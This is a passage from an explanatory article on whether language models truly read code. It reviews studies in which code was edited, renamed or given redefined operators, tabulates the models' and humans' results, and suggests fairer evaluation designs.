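A class groups related functions and data, and a multithreaded program runs several sequences of instructions at once. Neither the kind of edit nor its location had a statistically significant effect overall.

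Worse reading may not explain all of the steep fall. The programs also got longer, with a median of 60 lines when the explanation reflected the edit and 116 when it missed it. A short explanation has less room for each line of a long program, so it is more likely to leave out the line that changed.

Khatib and colleagues then tested human-written code, using 50 of the problems that Cohere had commissioned. They made one edit of each kind to each program and gave the 150 edited programs to both GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. One researcher judged the results.

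| Edit | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | 46.0% | 76.0% |
| Value | 58.0% | 92.0% |
| Decision | 44.0% | 88.0% |
| All | 49.3% | 85.3% |

The version of GPT-4 in both experiments dates from November 2023, so its scores are out of date. GPT-5.2 did far better, but nearly all the programs it was tested on were single functions. Khatib and colleagues did not test it on the 12 programs with different levels of complexity, so their study does not show whether its score would also fall sharply on code with several classes or threads.

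GPT-4's results also suggest that recall doesn't explain every miss. GPT-4 tracked 76.5% of the edits to single functions it had largely written, but only 49.3% of the edits to commissioned programs, which Cohere published after that version of GPT-4 came out. If memory of the original had been the main cause of the misses, GPT-4 should have done worse on the more familiar code. The comparison is rough because the commissioned problems were harder and the edits were different, but it suggests that difficulty mattered too.

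### Vague explanations and false ones

The scores combine two failures that need separating. An explanation may be too vague to reveal the edit, or it may say that the code still does what it did before. Khatib and colleagues found both in explanations of the following function, which is part of Kruskal's algorithm for connecting all the points in a network as cheaply as possible. The function finds the item that represents a group, by moving from each item to its parent until it reaches one that is its own parent:

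```python
def find(parent, x):
    if parent[x] == x:
        return x
    return find(parent, parent[x])
```

In one test, researchers replaced `return x` with a bare `return`, so the function found the right item but returned nothing. Both before and after the edit, GPT-4 explained that an item is the representative if it is its own parent but did not say what the function returned, so its explanation was too vague to reveal the change.

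In another test, researchers replaced `==` with `!=`, so the function stopped at any item that was not its own parent. GPT-4 still wrote, incorrectly, that the function would continue in that case.

Only a false explanation suggests that recall overrode reading. A vague one could still come from careful reading, because the prompt asked for plain English and did not mention return values. GPT-5.2 missed 22 of the 150 edits, so at most 14.7% of its explanations asserted the old behaviour without revealing the edit.

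A false explanation can have causes other than memory. Khatib and colleagues edited a shop program so that it printed the contents of each customer's cart instead of the money in their wallet, but left the printed label "Wallet:" unchanged. GPT-4's explanation was that the program printed wallet balances. The program contained no famous algorithm to recall, and the error seems to have come from the label.

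An explanation that mentions an edit can also be weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can restate a changed line without working out its effect. In one merge sort, the edit changed the check for lists longer than one item to a check for lists longer than two, which leaves lists of two items unsorted. GPT-4's explanation mentioned the new number, which was enough to count as a success. A stricter grader would have required the explanation to state the effect as well.

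### Explaining what the code was meant to do

One objection to the method is that people often want to know what code is for. Someone who asks about `get_min` may be better served by a description of its purpose than by a faithful description of a mistake in it. *Code Summaries as Diagnostic Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2025) had a model summarise faulty code before trying to repair it, in the hope that the summary would recover the intended behaviour. The summaries helped only under certain conditions.

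Describing the intent is not always a mistake. The best explanation of the edited `get_min` would say that the function is apparently meant to return the smallest item but actually returns the last one. GPT-4's explanation is harder to defend because it stated as fact that the function returned the smallest item.

Some studies have found the opposite tendency. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024), four models wrote the expected results for tests of code from 24 Java projects. These results mostly matched what the code did rather than what its programmers intended.

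Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in three large Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests a model wrote treated the fault as correct behaviour, and only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed it. However, the procedure encouraged the model to accept the faults, because it had up to six turns to revise each test until the test passed on the faulty code.

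The contrast may arise because a model's predictions about merge sort are much more confident than its predictions about an obscure Qiskit function. These studies did not check this possibility, and they had models write tests rather than prose explanations.

Telling the model to describe the code as it stands should reduce the confusion over intent. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) gave eight models Java and Python programs with one behaviour-changing edit each and asked for tests that would pass on the code provided. They made every request in a fresh session. Of the 23,977 tests that failed on the edited programs, 99% passed on the originals. If the models had only made random mistakes in working out the results, many of those tests should have failed on both versions.

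One original program counted how many different strings it received. The edited version ignored the last string, but GPT-5.2 still predicted a count of 10 for ten different strings. The correct count was 9.

On average, 66.5% of the tests for each edited program passed, compared with 100% for the original programs. This drop overstates the effect of the edits, because Haroon and colleagues kept only the programs for which a model's first set of tests all passed. A second set of tests for the original programs would probably have included some failures too.

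The researchers also made edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged, such as adding an `else` branch that does nothing. The average pass rate after these edits was 78.9%, about 12 percentage points higher than after behaviour-changing edits. This gap is a fairer estimate of the effect of changing the behaviour. GPT-5.2 did worse than average after behaviour-changing edits, with a pass rate of 56.2%.

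These results show that the models often expected the original behaviour, but they don't show that the models remembered the original program. A model could have worked out the usual behaviour from the rest of the code and overlooked a small change in one line. Someone judging a demonstration would still count that as a failure to read the code closely.

### Calling the edit a bug

When GPT-5.2 tracked an edit in the study by Khatib and colleagues, it described the code as wrong in more than 48% of cases, with words such as "bug" or "incorrect". These descriptions show that the model detected the edit, but Khatib and colleagues point out that it may have detected only a departure from a familiar pattern. A model trained on thousands of merge sorts with a `j += 1` line may detect that the line is missing. It might not detect a similar edit in a company's billing system, because it would have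 no standard version to compare the code with.

Current models find nearly all small edits when told there is one to find. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) planted 610 single-line faults in 144 short Python programs. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen 3.8 found between 98.2% and 99.9% of them without running the code. Their explanations were usually right too. Of 60 checked answers that named the exact line, 59 identified the planted fault.

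These results suggest that current models can see a one-line change in a short program, but they don't show how often the models would mention it in an ordinary explanation. Daxerer and colleagues told the models that each program contained exactly one bug and described what the program should do. The programs also solved public LeetCode problems from before July 2024, so the models could have known the correct versions.

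Another part of the experiment suggests that the models sometimes reacted to how code looked. Daxerer and colleagues rewrote the faulty programs without changing their behaviour. Some versions had conditions with a double negative, such as `not (not (x < 3))`, which means the same as `x < 3`. GPT-6 Luna and Qwen 3.8 still found at least 94% of the faults in these versions. But when they missed a fault they had found in the ordinary version, they blamed a double negative in about 70% of their wrong answers, even though such conditions made up less than 8% of the lines.

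The models had information that there was a bug, and an extra `not` is a common one, so they had some reason to flag it. Even so, a model's use of the word "bug" does not prove that it has worked out what the code does. A strange-looking edit may be easy to notice but hard to explain, especially if the resulting program crashes or never finishes. A change in the score after such an edit could come from the strangeness of the code rather than memory.

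### How well people find edits

People also do better with code they know. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, analysed results from 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java program alone and another with a chat model's help. For a third task, they only read the description. The experimenter then edited both of the participant's programs and a prepared solution to the third task, and asked the participant to find the edits.

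| Code | Edits found | Average time per edit found | Finds credited to memory | Wrong markings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 37 seconds | 59.3% | 2.4% |
| Written with a model | 80.0% | 60 seconds | 34.3% | 3.4% |
| Unseen | 66.9% | 109 seconds | not reported | 12.7% |

Oertel and colleagues caution that the figures for unseen code are not exactly comparable with the others, because that code contained five edits and the other programs contained four. This does not affect the comparison between the first two rows.

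Participants said that in code they had written alone, they found most of the edits by remembering the original. Memory helped them because they knew someone had changed the code. It could help a model in the same way when the model is told that there is a bug, but mislead it when it is only asked for an explanation.

The experiment shows that a perfect score is too strict a standard for reading, since participants who were looking for edits in short programs still missed about a third of the edits in code they hadn't seen before. They had a different task and different programs from GPT-5.2, so their results don't show whether people would beat it at explaining edited code.

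### A fairer version of the test

The simplest improvement is to ask about exact behaviour. An evaluator can tell the model to describe what the code does as written, even if it looks wrong, and then ask what the code returns for a particular input. The evaluator can then fairly count a vague answer as a failure, and the model has less room to describe what the code was meant to do.

It also helps to choose an edit that produces a sensible program. Deleting `j += 1` gives a program that nobody would want. This change to the comparison in `merge_sort` gives one that someone might:

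```python
if left[i] % 10 <= right[j] % 10:    # was: if left[i] <= right[j]:
```

In Python, `% 10` gives the remainder after dividing by 10, so the function now sorts positive whole numbers by their last digit. The evaluator could ask what the function returns for `[31, 12, 25, 41]`. A model that relies on the usual account of merge sort would answer `[12, 25, 31, 41]`. The edited function returns `[31, 41, 12, 25]`, keeping 31 ahead of 41 because their last digits are equal. The program runs normally, so the model can't get the answer just by detecting an error.

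A few harmless edits, such as changing `<` to `!=` in the loop, make useful decoys. A model that calls them bugs is probably reacting to how the code looks.

The remaining problem is that edited code may be harder to explain whether or not the original was famous. To measure this, the evaluator can make similar edits to unfamiliar code of about the same length and difficulty, and ask the same kinds of question before and after each edit. The effect of familiarity is then the difference between the two losses:

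extra loss on familiar code = (familiar score before − after) − (unfamiliar score before − after)

Here is a hypothetical result:

| Code | Score before the edits | Score after the edits | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
| Unfamiliar | 85% | 80% | 5 points |

The score fell 20 points more on the familiar code, which would be good evidence that knowing the original misled the model. If both scores had fallen by 25 points, the edits themselves would better explain the drop. If the score had fallen less on the familiar code, knowing the original might have helped the model notice the changes.

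## Removing the hints in names and comments

A behaviour-preserving edit changes how a program looks but not what it does, so a correct account of its behaviour should stay correct. The most useful edit of this kind replaces the identifiers, because a name can give away what code is for. Here is a made-up example:

```python
def validate_email(address):
    name, at, domain = address.partition("@")
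    return len(name) <= 8 and domain == "example.org"
```

A model that reads only the function's name could give the plausible but wrong explanation that the function checks whether an email address is valid. The function accepts only addresses at `example.org` with at most eight characters before the `@`, so it rejects `ana@gmail.com`. It also accepts `@example.org`, which isn't a valid address.

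Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) say in *When Names Disappear* that code conveys meaning through two channels. The first is structure, the operations and the order in which they run, which determines what the program does. The second is names, which tell a human reader what the programmer intended. Comments also belong to the second channel.

### Four sets of names for one function

Le and colleagues used four kinds of renaming. Applied to `validate_email`, they look like this:

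```python
# Neutral placeholders
def func1(var1):
    var2, var3, var4 = var1.partition("@")
    return len(var2) <= 8 and var4 == "example.org"

# Look-alike tokens
def lI1l(lIl1):
    l1Il, lIIl, l11l = lIl1.partition("@")
    return len(l1Il) <= 8 and l11l == "example.org"

# Terms from another field
def biopsy(plasma):
    femur, suture, retina = plasma.partition("@")
    return len(femur) <= 8 and retina == "example.org"

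# Misleading names
def is_strong_password(password):
    letters, symbol, digits = password.partition("@")
    return len(letters) <= 8 and digits == "example.org"
```

All four functions return the same results as the original. Placeholders only remove information. Look-alike tokens also make the variables hard to tell apart, and misleading names suggest a specific wrong answer, in this case that the function checks passwords.

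Renaming doesn't remove every hint. The text in quotation marks still suggests email addresses, and built-in names such as `partition` have to stay.

### Summaries without names

Le and colleagues asked four models to summarise programs from two benchmarks. ClassEval contains Python classes with descriptive names, while the contest solutions in LiveCodeBench often use single-letter names. The median variable name was about eight characters long in ClassEval and two in LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o graded each summary against a reference summary, and the researchers converted the grades to a scale of 0 to 100.

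| Model | ClassEval, original names | ClassEval, renamed | LiveCodeBench, original names | LiveCodeBench, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

Scores for summaries of whole classes, shown in the ClassEval columns, fell by an average of 18.6 points. Scores for summaries of the contest solutions fell by only 3.4 points.

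One of the ClassEval programs is a game of Minesweeper, with names such as `MinesweeperGame` and `check_won`. With those names, GPT-4o identified the game and described how a player wins. After the renaming, it described line by line how the code changes a grid, but never identified the game.

The second summary is less useful, but it is arguably better evidence that the model read the code. A model could produce much of the first from the name `MinesweeperGame` alone, but a description of the grid updates has to come from the code. The grading favored summaries like the first, because the reference summaries stated each program's purpose.

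A vague summary can also keep a stable score. One contest solution turns a string into a palindrome by comparing the letters at equal distances from the two ends and replacing both with whichever comes first in the alphabet. Le and colleagues quote a summary, identical before and after renaming, that describes the code as changing characters symmetrically to make a palindrome. It leaves out the alphabetical rule, which determines which palindrome the function returns.

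Researchers had long suspected that models relied heavily on names in tests like these. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2024), in *Analyzing the Performance of Large Language Models on Code Summarization*, tested models on 14,918 Python functions from public projects. They disguised each function's name by moving every letter one place along the alphabet, so that `get` became `hfu`, or replaced it with the name of another function. In another version, they deleted the body and left only the opening line. They scored the summaries against the programmers' own descriptions using BLEU, here on a scale of 0 to 100.

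| What the model saw | CodeT5 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original function | 17.66 | 19.23 | 22.41 |
| Disguised name | 11.59 | 18.72 | 21.25 |
| Another function's name | 11.34 | 15.69 | 21.23 |
| Opening line only | 13.94 | 11.90 | 18.16 |

CodeT5, a small model trained for this task, did better with only a function's opening line than with the complete function when its name was disguised. Even Llama 2 kept 81% of its score without seeing the function's body. Part of the reason is that programmers' descriptions often repeat words from the function's name, and BLEU scores are higher when a model's words match those in the description.

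Hockenmaier told LeadDev, in *AI models can't understand code. Does that matter?* (2024), that "these models don't really understand the underlying logic of the code". The results support this claim better for CodeT5 than for Llama 2. Llama 2 lost 1.2 points when it was given the wrong name and 4.3 when it was given no body, so the body clearly influenced its summaries.

### Predicting what renamed code returns

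A reader may need a program's names to understand its purpose, but can work out what it returns without them. Output prediction, in which a model states what a program returns for a given input without running it, should therefore be a fairer test of reading than asking for the program's purpose.

Le and colleagues selected the more complicated programs, 96 from LiveCodeBench and 37 from ClassEval. In a first experiment, for which they don't name the model, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 71.2% on LiveCodeBench and from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval. They then tested four models with each kind of renaming. These are the LiveCodeBench results:

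| Model | Original | Placeholders | Look-alikes | Another field | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 89.7% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 91.8% | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 65.3% | 56.4% | 63.9% | 75.5% |
| Mean | 90.4% | 83.5% | 76.3% | 81.1% | 87.2% |

Le and colleagues suggest that familiar names let a model retrieve stored answers, and that renaming prevents this. Not all the results in the table fit this explanation. Misleading names remove the familiar ones as thoroughly as placeholders do, yet they lower scores by only 3 points on average. The look-alike tokens, which a person would also struggle with, lower scores the most, perhaps because it is easy to confuse `lIl1` with `l1Il`.

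To look for stored answers directly, the researchers changed the inputs:

1. GPT-4o wrote a new input for each program, chosen so that the correct output differed from the one in the benchmark.
2. The researchers removed programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true or false, because a wrong answer could easily match the old output by chance.
3. The models predicted the output for the new input, and the researchers counted how often they gave the old output instead.
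4. They repeated the test with renamed code.

Suppose the benchmark's input makes a program return 17 and the new input makes it return 23. A model that answers 17 may have recalled the published answer, while one that answers 20 has probably made a mistake in following the code.

On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o gave the old output for 13 programs with their original names, 5 with look-alike names and 2 with misleading names. The counts for Llama 4 Maverick were 9, 5 and 3. DeepSeek V3 never gave the old output on LiveCodeBench. On ClassEval, it did so twice with the original names and never after renaming.

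Some of the 13 matches could be ordinary mistakes in following the code that happened to produce the old answer. But renaming made the models less accurate overall, so if such mistakes explained the matches, there should have been more matches after renaming, and there were fewer. This is good evidence that GPT-4o and Llama 4 sometimes recalled an output, and that the original names helped to prompt it. The researchers don't say how many programs remained after step 2, so the counts can't be converted to rates.

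However, recalled outputs explain little of the fall in accuracy. For GPT-4o, misleading names removed nearly all of the old outputs but lowered accuracy on the original inputs by only 0.6 points. Look-alike names removed fewer old outputs and lowered accuracy by 14.2 points. Most of that drop probably came from the difficulty of keeping track of the variables.

### Rewriting the instructions and adding distractions

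Other behaviour-preserving edits leave the names alone and rewrite the instructions. Laneve, Spanò and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Code Understanding in LLMs*, asked seven chatbots whether rewritten versions of 11 small programs were equivalent to the originals. One kind of rewriting passed a value through an extra variable:

```python
# Original
while n > 1:
    m = m * n
    n = n - 1

# Rewritten
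while n > 1:
    m = m * n
    tmp = n - 1
    n = tmp
```

Another rewrite replaced a fixed number with a calculation that always gives that number. The chatbots wrongly rejected about 41% of the equivalent versions, or about 29% when the prompt explained what kinds of rewriting to expect. When a version combined both kinds of rewriting, they were right 49.4% of the time, no better than guessing.

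Laneve and colleagues also mixed in versions with a real fault. The chatbots rejected about 93% of those, but without the explanation, they also rejected 46% of the correct versions in the same prompts. They generally tended to answer that two programs were different. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) also reports that simple edits significantly reduced models' accuracy at judging equivalence.

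The programs in the chatbot study had uninformative names from the start, but Laneve and colleagues found that all the chatbots quickly recognised even the less famous algorithms. The chatbots could therefore still have been recalling familiar text.

Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, asked ten models to find the faulty line in Java and Python programs. One program solved the N-Queens puzzle of placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The researchers made one of its loops stop a row too early, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the fault. They then renamed `solveNQueens` to `howManyQueens` and `board` to `final_result`, and added a comment describing the function as a count of the queens on the board. This time Claude blamed a line that was correct.

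Across the whole experiment, after edits like these, models missed 78% of the faults they had previously found. Misleading variable names lowered accuracy the least, to an average of 29.0%. Accuracy was 25.6% with misleading comments and 20.4% with dead code, meaning code that never runs or has no effect. In a car simulation, one model missed the faulty movement calculation and instead flagged a logging command in a block that could never run.

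The 78% figure probably overstates the effect of the edits. Haroon and colleagues edited only programs in which a model had already found the fault, and the models' first-time success rates were often below 40%. Some of those successes must have been lucky, and the model would have failed on a second attempt even without the edits. The researchers don't report retrying the unedited programs. The models also had to give the line number in programs that averaged 250 lines, so dead code could have caused some failures by making the lines harder to count.

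### Results for newer models

In the best results from 2026, a leading model predicted the outputs of code almost perfectly without helpful names. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, used CruxEval, a public benchmark of short Python functions. They replaced the variable names with common ones drawn at random from 50 large Python projects, so the new names were familiar but irrelevant. In separate tests, they changed the inputs, or left the code and inputs unchanged and added instructions about data types and errors to the prompt.

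| Model | Original | Renamed | New inputs | New instructions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 98.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 93.9% | 96.6% | 97.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 75.8% | 79.6% | 76.2% |

Gemini's small drop after renaming was not statistically significant. GPT-5.2 appears to have depended heavily on names, but it did just as badly when only the instructions changed, which reliance on names can't explain. Recall of the benchmark's published answers would explain the drop on new inputs, but it is less clear why extra instructions would disrupt that recall. Spiess and colleagues ran the models with default settings and told them to output only the answer, so the result may reflect how GPT-5.2 was set up more than what it can do.

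CruxEval is also an easy case, because its functions are short and their names give no hint of what they do. *CoRE* (2026) reports that the accuracy of eight leading models varied significantly between equivalent versions of the same program. The models also sometimes gave the right output after getting the intermediate steps wrong.

Even a strong model can repeat misleading names from the code it is given. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 kept plausible but wrong names when it reconstructed obfuscated code.

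### How much people depend on names

People also find code harder to follow without good names, so a worse summary after renaming doesn't prove that the model was recalling familiar text. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson gave nine professional developers six functions with either the original variable names or single letters. The original names helped with only three. In the other three functions, they were poor or even misleading. Avidan's thesis concludes that misleading names are worse than meaningless ones.

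Names seem to matter less when people predict outputs. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) tested 50 computer science students on short Python and JavaScript functions. The students were right 40.5% of the time with the original variable names, 38.7% with uninformative names and 38.0% with misleading ones. Each version received about 120 answers, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The effect on speed was clearer. Answers took an average of 140 seconds with the original code and about a minute longer after any of the edits.

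In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) gave the same functions to seven small open models. The best of them, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, scored 63.8% with the original names and 64.2% with uninformative ones, but only 51.8% with misleading ones. It outscored the students on every version, but misleading names lowered its score by 12 points and theirs by about 2. The most experienced students did better with misleading names, though there were too few of them for this to be strong evidence.

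A drop in output prediction is harder to explain away than a drop in stating intent, because the code still contains everything needed for the answer. Removing a name can also remove a legitimate shortcut, though, which may explain part of the drop. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) describes a model that recognised the name of a Java method, `binomialCoefficient`, and worked out the answer from the standard formula without following the code. This shortcut works only if the method is correct, so a right answer with the original name is weak evidence that the model read the code.

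### Using renaming in an evaluation

Neutral placeholders are the best default because they remove hints without adding new difficulties. Misleading names are useful as a separate, harder test, but look-alike tokens mostly test whether a model can tell similar strings apart. Le and colleagues have released ClassEval-Obf, a version of ClassEval with all four kinds of renaming, but later models may train on it. An evaluator can avoid this by applying new names to the code that the audience will see. Removing comments in a separate step helps show which hints mattered.

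The evaluator should then run the program's tests, because renaming can break code. If a program looks up a function using its name as a string, as in `getattr(cart, "save")`, renaming `save` elsewhere makes the lookup fail. The tests need the new names too, and the model shouldn't see the old ones, since a name like `test_validate_email` would reveal the code's purpose.

The average score can hide much of the effect. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), a study of models that write checks for hardware designs, includes a striking case. Renaming raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite by 9.8 points, yet the model lost 19.5% of the answers it had previously got right. An evaluator should therefore match each answer with its counterpart and report the losses as well as the change in the average:

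loss rate = answers right before and wrong after ÷ answers right before

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with the original names. After renaming, it gets 70 of those 80 right, plus 8 that it had missed before, for a total of 78. The score falls by only 2 points, but the loss rate is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. Some answers would change even without renaming, so the evaluator should also ask every question again about the unedited code. If the model then misses 4 of the 80, or 5%, renaming accounts for about 7.5 percentage points of the loss rate.

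In the hardware study, adding unnecessary parentheses reduced the same model's correct answers by 27.0%, more than renaming did. Such an edit is a useful control because it shows how much a model's answers change when the code looks different but every name stays the same.

For questions about purpose, the evaluator also needs a few programmers who haven't seen the code to try to explain the renamed version. If they can't tell that `func1` is meant to check email addresses, the evaluator shouldn't mark the model down for the same failure. The model should still be able to say that `func1("@example.org")` returns `True`.

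## Unfamiliar languages and redefined symbols

Renaming identifiers doesn't change the programming language. A plus sign still adds and `while` still starts a loop, so a model can apply everything it learned about Python to a program full of placeholder names. A tester can go further by changing the rules of the language and giving the model the new rules in the prompt. This is more novel than a made-up rule in one function, because the model has to look up what every line means. If the new rules reuse familiar symbols, a model that relies on recall will also misread nearly every line, whereas after a small edit to an ordinary program it would misread only one.

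Suppose the rules of a small C-like language swap some operators, so that `+` subtracts, `-` adds, `*` divides and `/` multiplies. Here is a three-line program:

```c
x = 8;
y = x + 4;
z = x * y;
```

| Line | Normal rules | Swapped rules |
|---|---|---|
| `x = 8;` | x is 8 | x is 8 |
| `y = x + 4;` | y is 12 | y is 4 |
| `z = x * y;` | z is 96 | z is 2 |

Asking for the final value of `z` is a good test because different mistakes lead to different answers. A model that ignores the new rules will answer 96. If it applies the new rule for `+` but not the one for `*`, it will answer 32. If it applies only the new rule for `*`, it will answer 0, because the language drops the fraction when it divides 8 by 12.

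### A language in which plus means minus

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, turned this idea into a benchmark called PLSemanticsBench. They designed a stripped-down version of the language C and wrote out its rules in formal notation. The rule for addition looks roughly like this:

if v3 = v1 + v2, then ⟨v1 + v2, σ⟩ → v3

Here σ stands for the current values of all the program's variables, and the arrow means "becomes". The swapped version changes the condition to v3 = v1 − v2, so an expression with a plus sign now becomes the difference of the two numbers.

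This notation has a separate rule for each tiny step, such as working out the left side of a sum before the right. Thimmaiah and colleagues also wrote the rules in K, a system that can run programs directly from a description of their language. Each K rule covers more of the work.

The benchmark has three versions of the language:

- Normal: every symbol has its usual meaning.
- Swapped: six pairs of operators trade meanings. They are `+` and `-`, `*` and `/`, `<` and `>`, `<=` and `>=`, `==` and `!=`, and the symbols for "and" and "or".
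- New symbols: letters from Caucasian Albanian, a rarely used script, replace all the operators and keywords.

The researchers adapted 162 short programs by hand from public solutions to programming problems and gave the variables random names. Each model received the rules and a program, and had to state the value of every variable at the end. These are the results for four of the eleven models with the K rules. The first column of scores is for the normal programs without any rules in the prompt:

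| Model | No rules given | Normal | Swapped | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| o3-mini | 94% | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-Llama 70B | 80% | 88% | 2% | 58% |

The scores without rules are a control that measures how well the models do from training alone. All four had already learned how a C-like language behaves, so their high scores on the normal version are weak evidence that they used the rules in the prompt. Gemini's 97% on the swapped version is much stronger evidence, because a model that relied on the usual meanings would get most of those programs wrong.

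Thimmaiah and colleagues first checked that the models could read the notation by asking them multiple-choice questions that required matching rules with plain-English descriptions. Most models scored close to 100% on all three versions. The low scores on swapped programs therefore came mainly from failing to apply rules that the models could interpret correctly one at a time.

The notation used for the rules also affected scores. QwQ 32B, an open model that writes out its reasoning, scored 71% on swapped programs with the K rules but 7% with the finer-grained ones, although the swapped operators were the same. o3-mini did better with the finer-grained rules, scoring 63% against 41% with the K rules. A single score may therefore depend as much on the notation as on the model's tendency to follow rules.

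### Why swapped symbols are usually harder than new ones

A model has no stored meaning for a new symbol, so when it reaches a Caucasian Albanian letter between two numbers, it has to find the matching rule before it can continue. If `+` is redefined instead, nothing about `x + 4` prompts the model to check the rules, and the familiar meaning immediately gives a plausible answer.

Step-by-step reasoning doesn't solve this problem. It raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 29% to 75% on the normal version and from 12% to 56% with new symbols, but the score on the swapped version went from 4% to 3%. The reasoning helped the model follow a program and look up strange symbols, but it still used the usual meanings of familiar ones.

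Even so, a score of 2% or 3% doesn't mean that a model always ignored the rules, because one slip anywhere in a program can make the final values wrong. If a program uses swapped operators 20 times and a model reverts to the usual meaning 5% of the time, it will get the whole program right only 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). A model that applied the new meaning 82% of the time would score about 2%. Evaluators can measure how often a model slips by using very short programs or asking for the value of each variable after every line.

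Most of the models in this study date from 2024 or 2025, and all are now old. Gemini's result is still useful because it shows that a 2025 model could override habit almost every time on short programs.

### Long and deeply nested programs

Gemini did much worse on longer programs. Thimmaiah and colleagues had a language model translate 165 contest solutions from C++ into their language, and made another 165 programs with a fuzzer. The fuzzer chose statements at random, kept each program valid, and became less likely to start a new loop or condition as the nesting got deeper.

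These are Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores with the K rules:

| Programs | Median lines | Median steps when run | No rules given | Normal | Swapped | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 19 | 20 | 93% | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| Translated | 106 | 180 | 91% | 94% | 85% | 91% |
| Fuzzer-generated | 794 | 190 | 73% | 69% | 26% | 49% |

On the fuzzer-generated programs, Gemini got 31% wrong even when every symbol had its normal meaning. Habit can't explain those failures, so an evaluator who tested only the swapped version would attribute too many failures to habit.

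The number of steps can't be the main cause either, because the translated programs took nearly as many steps to run. But the fuzzer-generated programs were more than seven times as long, and a typical one had conditions nested seven deep, with only two of those levels running. A model had to work out which parts of the program to skip and keep track of many more links between variables. Thimmaiah and colleagues used a regression to separate these influences and found that nesting was the main source of difficulty in the human-written programs, while size and the flow of values between variables mattered more in the other two sets.

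Swapping the operators also lowered scores more as the programs got harder. Gemini's score fell by 3 points on the human-written programs, 9 on the translated ones and 43 on the fuzzer-generated ones. More operators give a model more chances to make a mistake, and a model tracking hundreds of lines may also be more likely to revert to the usual meanings.

### Judging whether a program is valid

Giving the final value of every variable is hard, so a model might understand the rules and still fail. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) used the same language for a task with a much shorter answer. A model had to say whether a program would run without an error and, if not, which rule it broke.

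Each of 491 valid programs had five invalid versions. Each invalid version contained one of these errors: dividing by zero, taking the remainder of a division by zero, using an undeclared variable, placing a `break` outside a loop, or placing a `continue` outside a loop. `break` ends a loop early, and `continue` skips to the loop's next round.

They tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters. These are some of the results on human-written programs with the K rules:

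| Model | Normal | Swapped | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 99% | 77% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, with reasoning | 99% | 81% | 72% |
| Ministral 3 14B, with reasoning | 99% | 79% | 91% |
| Ministral 3 14B, answer only | 90% | 75% | 32% |

Across all the models and both notations, the median drop was 19 points for swapped operators and 32 for new symbols, the reverse of the usual pattern in PLSemanticsBench. The task's design probably explains much of this. Swapping `*` and `/` changes how a division by zero looks, so `8 * 0` is now an error and `8 / 0` is not. The other four errors look the same, because `%`, `break` and `continue` keep their meanings. With new symbols, the model has to look up every symbol.

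This also means the swapped scores are little evidence that any of the models followed the swapped rules. Division by zero accounts for one-sixth of the programs, so a model that ignored the new meanings could get all of those wrong and still score about 83%. None of the models scored above 81% on the swapped human-written programs. This fits the conclusion by Marinov and colleagues that the models relied on what they had learned in training.

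The two rows for Ministral suggest that the reversal also occurred because many of the models in this study answered without written reasoning, which left them no room to look up each symbol first. Without reasoning, new symbols lowered Ministral's score by 58 points. With reasoning, they lowered it by only 8, while swapping lowered it by 20.

Length still affected scores when the answer was short. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B's score with normal symbols fell from 99% on the human-written programs to 89% on the fuzzer-generated ones, and its score with swapped operators fell from 77% to 58%.

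### Solving easy problems in very strange languages

Another approach is to use an existing language that few people write. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, chose five esoteric languages, which programmers invent as jokes or puzzles:

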